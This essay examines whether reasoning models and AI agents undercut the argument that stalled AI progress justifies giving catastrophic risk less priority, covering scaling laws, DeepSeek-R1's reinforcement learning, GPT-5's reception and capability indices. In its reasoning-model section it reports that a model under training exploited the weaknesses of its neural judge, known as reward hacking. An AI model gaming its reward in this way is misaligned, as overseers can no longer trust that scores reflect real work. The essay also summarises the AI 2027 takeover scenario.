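# Do reasoning models and AI agents refute the case for giving catastrophic AI risk less priority?

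## Pretraining, reasoning models and agents

In 2024 and 2025, some officials, scientists and commentators argued that progress in artificial intelligence had stalled or slowed. They concluded that governments should give less attention to catastrophic risk (mass harm, or loss of human control over AI) and more to present harms such as fraud, discrimination, surveillance and job loss. This is the plateau argument. The capability reply is that the plateau argument fails because two newer kinds of system, reasoning models and agents, kept gaining in ability. Both sides rely on claims about how companies improve large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies do this in several ways, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating them as one.

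### Pretraining and its scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge collection of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. The model learns grammar, chemistry and Python because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

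Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of such a scaling law, which in simple notation is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that remains however large the training run, because text is partly unpredictable. More computation can reduce only the other term, the reducible loss. To halve it, a developer must multiply C by a factor k such that k^a = 2, which means k = 2^(1/a). With a = 0.05, k is 2^20, or about a million.

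The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan and colleagues, and their fit has no floor term, so the million-fold price is strictly a price for halving the whole loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reads the same figure off their graph: the loss goes from 6 to 3 while computation grows a million times. Later work is kinder. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

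$$L = 1.69 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

If a developer splits the budget optimally between N and D, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C to the power −0.15. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found somewhat larger exponents, 0.35 and 0.37. The last column below is calculated from the published exponents.

| Fit | Exponent on computation | Extra computation to halve the loss above the floor |
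|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.15 | about 90 times |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.18 | about 50 times |

The rows measure different things, which explains part of the gap. Under the newer law, loss can't fall below 1.69, so no amount of computation takes a model from a loss of 3 to a loss of 1.5. Forethought can therefore call the newer law worse than the old one, even though reducing the loss above that floor takes much less computation under the newer law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the remaining disagreement largely to Kaplan's group not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of the small models it studied.

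These scaling laws implied diminishing returns from the start. According to Forethought, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With Kaplan's exponent, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by 19%, and with Hoffmann's it cuts the reducible loss nearly in half. Users noticed each of those steps, but each further step requires another 70-fold increase in computation. Loss is also only a proxy, since a small drop in it can accompany a large change in what a model can do or what customers will pay for, and the laws don't predict which skills will appear when.

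Data also became a constraint, because larger training runs need much more text than people in 2020 thought, and good text is finite. Kaplan's group had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which beat Gopher, a model four times larger, on the same computing budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

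### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within about a week that the results of larger pretraining runs were disappointing AI companies. The Information published first, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its story at length. OpenAI employees told The Information that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better at coding at all.

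Reuters's *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus performed better than the older version, but by less than its size and cost warranted. The investor Marc Andreessen said that month that models were reaching the same ceiling. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) counts his remark among the first signs of a plateau. Its author, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling approach, had predicted in 2022 that scaling would hit a wall.

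Heads of the leading laboratories disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the scaling laws empirical regularities and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain they would.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed employees. Sutskever had by then founded a competing company with, he said, a different approach, while Altman and Amodei had investors to reassure. Neither the Reuters nor the Bloomberg story gives a loss figure, so outsiders could not tell whether loss had departed from the predicted curve or the companies had expected too much from it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) takes seriously the second possibility, that the law may still hold for anyone with enough computation and data, but developers can no longer exploit it because they lack high-quality text. By his figures, the indexed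 web still holds about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-sized run uses, so the shortage would be of quality. Still, several independent accounts from three companies agree, and Sutskever held to his view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the years from 2026 as a new age of research.

### How a reasoning model learns

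On 12 September 2024, two months before those reports, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and an algorithm strengthens behavior that earns a reward. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That makes DeepSeek's model the best public example, though it is now a historical one.

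DeepSeek started from a finished pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had read 14.8 trillion tokens. The training then repeated one cycle thousands of times. It took a problem with a known answer, say from a mathematics competition. The model wrote 16 separate attempts, which differed because it chose each token partly at random. A simple program marked them: it compared the final number with the right one or, for a coding problem, ran the submitted code against tests. It gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. For each attempt i with reward r_i the algorithm then computed an advantage,

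$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and adjusted the parameters so that the text of attempts with a positive advantage became likelier and the text of the others less likely, within a limit on how far one update could move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and count only correctness, with a reward of 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success pulls harder than a common one. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The pretrained model must therefore already succeed now and then, and DeepSeek itself credits the mathematics and code in the pretraining data for supplying plausible attempts to select from. (Whether this kind of training adds ability or only brings out what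 was there is a dispute in its own right.)

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 problems in each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, the share of problems that the model solved on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from 16 tries raised it to 86.7%. Over training, the attempts also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly stopped to recheck its work, though DeepSeek had not taught it to. Presumably longer and more careful attempts were right more often, so the algorithm kept making them more likely. However, accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

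That model, R1-Zero, produced text that mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. The released version, R1, went through further rounds of training on written examples and human preferences, and scored 79.8% on the same exam. Newer models have long since exceeded these scores.

This training recipe depends on a program that can check the model's answers. It suits verifiable tasks, whose results a machine can check automatically and quickly, such as proofs, numerical answers and code with tests. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a second neural network as the judge, and the model being trained began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore confined that kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round. Software engineering has tests, but they run slowly, so DeepSeek applied little reinforcement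 learning there and reported no great improvement over its ordinary model. Marcus, an outside observer, made the same point. He said that companies with reasoning models all demonstrated them on mathematics and coding, where verified data is plentiful, and that the open-ended real world offers nothing comparable.

### Paying for thought at the time of the answer

A reasoning model shifts part of the computation from training to use. Inference-time computation is the computing power a model uses while it answers, and a chain of several thousand tokens takes far more of it than a one-line reply. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more inference-time computation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model of the time, solved 12% of the AIME problems. o1 solved 74% on one try, 83% with a vote among 64 tries,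 and 93% when a scoring function picked the best of 1,000.

In those last figures, a thousand tries raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. OpenAI's charts have computation on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line on them means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation by the same factor, much as in pretraining. Ord estimates roughly that multiplying inference-time computation by ten often helps about as much as multiplying pretraining computation by somewhere between three and ten. He adds that many techniques stop helping after a point, and that the gains are largest where a machine can check the answer or where a person would need a long time to work it out. Developers can also spread the one-time cost of pretraining over all their users, whereas inference costs money for every question.

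Even so, the approach spread quickly. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 that April. GPT-5, which combined quick answers and longer reasoning in one product, followed in August 2025. Its mixed reception revived the plateau argument.

### From a model to an agent

By itself, a language model only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The loop is ordinary software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a file editor. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request. The loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the budget runs out. For example, an agent fixing a bug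 might read the code, run the tests, change a line, run the tests again, get a different error and try something else.

In late 2024, agents were still mostly a promise. The Bloomberg story that NDTV carried described them as tools that book flights or send emails for a user, and quoted Altman as expecting them to feel like the next giant breakthrough. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek thought this would be easy to fix, because reinforcement learning can reward a sequence of actions as well as a chain of reasoning, if something checks the outcome.

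Better reasoning can help agents complete long tasks. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 100-action task only 37% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its errors can do much better, and training strengthened R1-Zero's tendency to recheck its work.

### One input and the whole

Sutskever's plateau was in the returns to one input, pretraining computation. The steep rise in AIME scores came from two others, reinforcement learning and inference-time computation, and agents add tools. CFG, a European think tank, based its reply to the November reports, *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, on the point that pretraining is only one part of AI development. Weak pretraining could still eventually hold back reinforcement learning, which needs a pretrained model good enough to succeed sometimes. Ord describes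 how reasoning models could in turn help pretraining by generating large numbers of proofs and programs and keeping the ones that check out, which would supply the high-quality data it lacks.

Even if larger pretraining runs yield smaller gains, other inputs could still improve AI capability. The plateau argument therefore needs the further premise that nothing else makes up the difference. Proponents of the capability reply reject that premise, but high scores in competition mathematics are not enough to support their case. They have to show that the other inputs keep improving capability, including on tasks that a machine can't easily grade.

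## The argument that stalled progress lowers the priority of catastrophic risk

Whether AI progress has slowed is a question about technology, but the plateau argument ends in advice to governments. It takes five steps to get there:

1. Progress in AI has stalled or slowed.
2. A catastrophe would require abilities well beyond those of today's systems.
3. Those abilities are therefore distant, or may never arrive.
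4. Governments have limited attention, money and legislative time, and rules are costly to follow.
5. Governments should therefore concentrate on present harms, or make fewer and lighter rules.

Progress doesn't have to stop for the argument to work. Proposals for drastic measures, such as licences to train large models or limits on computing power, drew much of their urgency from forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. If progress is slower than those forecasts assumed, much of the urgency goes, and officials can wait to write rules until they know what a dangerous system looks like. Meanwhile, people who have lost their savings to scammers using cloned voices need help now.

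Few people asserted all five steps. Some argued only that progress had slowed, others only that AGI was not close, and those who also discussed policy disagreed about what should follow.

### The evidence for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. At the launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. Two days later, in *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. His main evidence was how small the advance was. People had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, but he found GPT-5 barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. GPT-5 also did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Marcus also made his case in an essay for The New York Times.

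Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher, made a similar comparison in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, which first appeared in The Conversation on 11 August. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many academic subjects, GPT-5 scored 42% and Grok 4 reportedly scored 44%. The main technical novelty Rovatsos found was a router, a component that selects which OpenAI model answers a question and how much effort to spend on it. He speculated that the new reasoning model behind it was just existing models pushed to work harder. If so, he thought OpenAI might be admitting that language models could not improve much further towards AGI.

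These scores show that OpenAI had lost its lead. But they are a poor measure of the field's progress since GPT-4, because Grok 4 was a month old and had benefited from everything developers had learned in that time.

Critics also pointed to errors that a person with a doctorate would not make. Calcalist's *AI plateau?* (2025) reported that GPT-5 counted three b's in "blueberry" and described the fifth leg in a user's picture of a five-legged zebra as an optical illusion. Marcus added that it had trouble following the rules of chess, though he granted that it answered several of his own first questions correctly and failed only on images. He attributes such failures to distribution shift: neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on problems that don't. He supported this with a study from Arizona State University, which called step-by-step reasoning in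 language models a "brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. But the researchers had trained their own model for the experiment, so Marcus was extrapolating when he applied the result to the latest commercial systems.

Many users disliked the product. OpenAI had withdrawn its older models, and 3,000 people signed a petition to get one of them back. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to Calcalist, one user complained that the new model's prose was sterile, like asking a mathematics professor to be Emily Dickinson. That complaint is about style and is compatible with large gains in mathematics. Marcus also noted that on Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. But that bet was on OpenAI's position relative to its rivals, so the odds could have fallen just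 as far if every company had been making rapid progress.

Complaints of this kind don't explain why progress would slow, but Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote about the launch for The New Yorker, offered an explanation. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a post that summarises his article, he attributes the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 to larger pretraining runs. When those runs began to disappoint, he writes, companies turned to post-training, meaning any further training of a finished pretrained model, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. He compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and says that since GPT-4 companies have been tuning the cars they already had.

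Newport supplies the premise that the reports of late 2024 left open. He thinks post-training raises scores on particular benchmarks and makes products incrementally better, but doesn't produce another large leap in what people can do with them. His post offers little evidence for this beyond a remark by Marcus, who told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were a lot more useful than those of 2024.

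Other outlets went further. In a Futurism story headlined *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins described progress as slowing to a crawl. Fortune (2025) listed the disappointment over GPT-5 and companies' enormous spending on data centres among several warning signs of a financial bubble. In *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, Marcus counted CNN, Futurism and The New Yorker among the outlets whose coverage had shifted toward his view.

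However, this consensus was less independent than it looked, because much of the coverage relied on one critic, Marcus, and his reading of one product launch. Newport interviewed him, Futurism repeated what he had told The New Yorker, and Calcalist quoted his blog at length.

### From a slowdown to a distant danger

Calcalist explicitly connected GPT-5's performance to catastrophic risk. In March 2023, days after GPT-4 appeared, hundreds of experts had called for a pause of at least six months in the development of more powerful models. Calcalist concluded from GPT-5 that their fears were misplaced, because the model was "simply not that impressive". But the experts had warned about what AI companies might build as they competed to make more powerful systems, and a single unimpressive model two years later is weak evidence about what that competition will eventually produce.

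David Sacks, the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, was the most influential person to argue that the danger was remote, but he didn't claim that progress had slowed. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported that he wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the post in full. Sacks said the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave every competitor behind and soon become a superintelligence, far more capable than any human.

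He saw the opposite happening. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies overtook one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible once a take-off had begun. The models were also becoming specialised in areas such as coding and mathematics. People still had to set the models' goals, give them context and check their output, often several times. He called this situation "Goldilocks", with five American companies competing hard and nobody in sole control.

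Sacks also wrote that the top companies were making "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance". So he doesn't assert the first step of the plateau argument, and he bases the third on the pattern of competition instead. His evidence counts against the idea that one company had already started to pull away from the rest. It doesn't show how fast the group is advancing, since companies can stay level with each other at any speed, and the period before a take-off could look the same. Sacks acknowledged that the race was highly dynamic and that the picture could change.

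Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed the post. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. A disappointing release can make AGI within a year or two less likely, but "imminent" covered forecasts that ran to 2027 and beyond, and nobody could have proven those wrong by August 2025.

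The version closest to the full argument appeared in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The article disputes *AI 2027*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one ending, kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. It says the scenario assumes that progress will compound at a fixed or rising rate, whereas research fields from antibiotics to railways have followed an S-curve, with a burst of discoveries and then diminishing returns. It claims that AI progress is "gradually slowing down", not that it has hit a wall.

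To explain the slowdown, City Journal quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the computing power that different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution. In other words, if one sorts tasks by the logarithm of the computing power they need, they form a bell curve. In symbols, the share S of tasks that machines can do is

$$S = \Phi\left(\frac{\log C - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where C is the available computing power, μ is the logarithm of what the median task needs, σ is the spread of the bell curve, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If C grows exponentially, log C rises by the same amount every year, so machines move along the curve at a steady speed. Going from two spreads below the median to one spread below it adds about 14 percentage points to the share of tasks. The next two moves of the same length add about 34 points each, and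 the one after that adds only 14 again.

The model predicts that progress will accelerate until machines pass the middle of the curve, then slow down. City Journal's case therefore depends on whether AI has passed that point, and it says only that "preliminary evidence" suggests AI "may" have crossed the threshold. The model also does not place the tasks involved in a catastrophe at the far end of the curve, and writing a computer virus might be much easier than running a company.

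That objection applies to nearly every version of the argument. The argument's second step, that catastrophe requires abilities well beyond today's, is the least defended of the five. Sacks and Krishnan discuss take-off and AGI, and City Journal discusses a human extinction scenario. A group that used AI to release a pathogen or shut down a power grid would need neither AGI nor self-improving AI.

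### Fewer rules, or different ones

City Journal argues for lighter regulation. It cites an estimate by Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. He also found that a single reporting rule from the US Commerce Department could take a business up to 1,140 hours. City Journal argues that such rules raise fixed costs, which keeps start-ups out and protects large companies. It welcomes the veto of SB 1047, a California bill that AI safety groups had strongly supported.

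The top of Rinehart's cost range is about 44 times the bottom, which makes the cost hard to weigh against any benefit. City Journal also says that current laws in California and Europe govern technology and data, not AI specifically. Such costs are a reason to be wary of any rule, including one against fraud or discrimination, so they give no reason to prefer rules on present harms to rules on catastrophic ones.

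In his post, Sacks proposed no particular law or repeal, and he didn't ask for more attention to present harms. He called apocalyptic predictions of job loss as overhyped as AGI. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power in which officials use companies' "Trust & Safety" work for censorship. He saw competition between companies as the main safeguard.

Others saw the same plateau and wanted more regulation. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci wrote that GPT-5 had exposed a plateau in the technology, and he called for independent audits, whistle-blower protection, and a federal AI safety board with the power to pause or recall dangerous systems. He argued that if AGI is far off, companies have misled investors, and much of the stock market now depends on their promises.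 If AGI is close, in his view, a company that can't manage a product launch shouldn't be building it unsupervised. Kaymakci accepts the first step of the plateau argument but rejects its conclusion, because he isn't certain enough of the plateau to base policy on it alone.

Someone who expects slow progress can also conclude that governments should prepare differently rather than less. Lawfare published a critique of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had forecast AGI by 2027. According to the critique, if AGI were three years away, national security agencies could justify nearly anything, from nationalising AI laboratories to shutting out foreign researchers, and such measures could stifle the research that would make AI safe. A longer timeline removes that justification. But it is not a reason for the world to stop caring, according to the critique, because the extra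 years give researchers and policymakers time to prepare more effectively.

Some critics of the focus on catastrophe have never relied on the claim that AI progress has stalled. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objects that the promise of AGI skews debates about what AI is already doing. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan reports a widespread feeling that GPT-5 wasn't all that great. He says he finds the model amazing, but he still calls the existential threat fanciful.

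### What Marcus and Newport said in 2026

By 2026, both men were talking less about how fast AI was improving and more about how narrow the improvement was. Around February, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accepted that language models did well on benchmarks and had solved some open problems in mathematics. They denied that this amounted to general intelligence, by which they meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations.

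In May, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a chart indicating that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was "a real advance" and that Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models. But he objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that few exponential trends last. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that an AI system can do. He concluded that there was no need "(yet?)" to panic. According to the published summary of a podcast episode from the same month, *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?*, Newport (2026) similarly read the chart as a record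 of better coding tools, not of a general rise in intelligence.

Marcus had allowed for this in August 2025, when he described AI as making real progress on some dimensions and stuck on others. But that narrower claim gives less support to the plateau argument. In May he noted that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but the trend itself was rising. He also attributed many of the recent gains to the conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. That matters to his long dispute with people who believe in pure scaling, but a cyberattack can do the same damage whichever part of the system made it possible.

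Marcus's case against warnings of imminent AGI changed too. The plateau argument treats such warnings as a waste of scarce attention. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, from about March 2026, he argued that the warnings had done active damage. He wrote that people who wanted to slow AI down had given AI companies free publicity, and convinced the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival, by proclaiming that language models would soon change the world. His example was the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI after Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. But Marcus says only that AGI talk "perhaps" influenced Hegseth, and governments have wanted many military technologies without being promised superintelligence.

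In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks but rejected his forecast. He wrote that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks, and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse.

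Some of the risks Marcus lists are catastrophic, though. In a New Year interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (Asia Business Daily), he named cybercrime, disinformation and deepfake pornography as the current dangers, and called keeping AI under human control the most important long-term problem. He didn't expect AI to exterminate humanity, but he thought it realistic that disinformation, bioterrorism or military misjudgement involving AI would do humanity serious harm. In March he warned that unreliable AI in war might lead to thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths. So he sees the weakness of current systems as a source of danger, and doesn't accept that mass harm would require much better ones. On 5 October 2026 he told Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths and that the White House's reliance on companies to police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable, and he asked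 for more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

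## The reply from reasoning and agent gains

Replies to the coverage of GPT-5 appeared within weeks of its launch. The journalist Garrison Lovely published one of the fullest, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, in his newsletter, Obsolete. In September 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, answered Marcus's New York Times essay and the White House officials who had dismissed imminent AGI. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the case more generally in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker.

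All of them hold that AI kept improving. That claim could support the conclusion that progress did not stall, that AGI might be only a few years away, or that a catastrophe is likely. The evidence is much better for the first conclusion than for the other two.

### Why people missed the gains

Lovely mainly objects that journalists compared GPT-5 with the wrong models. They measured it against rivals that were a few months old, whereas they had measured GPT-4 against GPT-3, which was almost three years older. "If GPT-4 came out today, it would be dead on arrival," he wrote. GPT-5 could take in 400,000 tokens at a time, up from 33,000 for GPT-4, and the price of processing a million tokens had fallen from $37.50 to $3.44. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 69 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 25, lower than at least 136 newer models.

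How large GPT-5's improvement looks depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores GPT-5 at 150.0 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Grok 4 at 146.9 and the original GPT-4 at 126.2. Marcus and Rovatsos compared GPT-5 with Grok 4, a gap of 3 points, while the gap to GPT-4 is 24 points. By Epoch's figures, nine other models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the average step was only 2.4 points.

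The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* covers a longer period. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. Mowshowitz made the same point about OpenAI's releases, noting that only GPT-3.5 came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Users already had most of the improvement by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.

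Many users also had little chance to notice these gains. Lovely argued that reasoning models had improved most in mathematics and programming, where non-specialists can't easily tell a good answer from a very good one. Mowshowitz added that people who ask simple questions won't be much happier with a more intelligent model, because the old one already answered them well.

GPT-5 may also not have been the best OpenAI could do. Lovely thought the company could have given the name to o3, which had beaten the previous best scores on hard mathematics, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and had not scaled it up much. The company already had an unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mowshowitz and Lovely both blamed much of the bad reception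 on the launch, and Lovely's list of the company's mistakes included technical bugs and uncertainty about which model was answering.

These explanations are a good reply to anyone who judges the whole field by one product, but a weaker reply to Newport, who complained that the later gains had not changed what people could do as much as the earlier ones had. Lovely partly agrees with Newport. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and the training that fixed this made ChatGPT possible. Lovely thinks fewer thresholds of that kind remain, so later improvements will tend to feel less dramatic.

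He also conceded that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown. METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete rose 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second increase took 29 months, compared with 34 for the first, so monthly growth was slightly faster.

Lovely worried that the mistaken story was already affecting policy. As an example of how it spread, he cited a Financial Times article that quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications instead of abstract ideas like AGI. The newspaper left out the rest of his remark, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, and updated the article after Brundage complained. Lovely also noted that President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China shortly after Sacks's post, but the timing is weak evidence that the post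 led to the decision.

### How a full scale hides progress

Alex Wilkins of New Scientist (not the Futurism writer of the same surname) had reported that many benchmarks showed a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Lovely asked which ones, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%.

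GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU, which left only 14, so no later model could repeat the jump. This is called saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark can no longer show improvement. HumanEval had more room, and whether GPT-5 improved on it less than GPT-4 did depends on whether one counts points or errors. GPT-5 gained 26 points, far fewer than GPT-4's 67. But GPT-5 cut the share of failed problems from 33% to 6.6%, a fifth of GPT-4's errors, while GPT-4 had cut GPT-3's errors only to a third.

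Neither way of counting is neutral, but there is a standard model of test scores that explains why percentage points mislead near the top. Epoch AI uses curves of this shape to relate a model's place on the ECI to its score on each benchmark. In simple notation,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Each fixed gain in C multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. On HumanEval the odds went from about 2 to 1 for GPT-4 to about 14 to 1 for GPT-5, a factor of seven. Suppose a model scores 50% on some test and each of its next three successors multiplies the odds by seven. They will score 87.5%, 98% and 99.7%. All three steps in capability are equal, but they add 38 points, then 10, then 2.

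This removes one piece of evidence for a slowdown but provides no evidence of progress, because a model that had barely improved would also gain only a few points on MMLU. HumanEval's problems had been public for years, so newer models may have seen solutions in their training data.

Lovely therefore turned to harder tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and OpenAI reported almost 97% for GPT-5 Pro without tools, which left little room for improvement on that test too. SWE-Bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility because OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of its problems during training.

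### The index after GPT-5

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so hardly any test covers both GPT-4 and the models of 2026. The ECI addresses this by linking many tests. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, Epoch can use their results to estimate how much harder the new test is, and then place models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Globaia, a site that republishes the index, explains that the units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch refits the whole scale each time it adds models or tests, which can move old scores by a few points.

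The table gives some of the record-holders in the version of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

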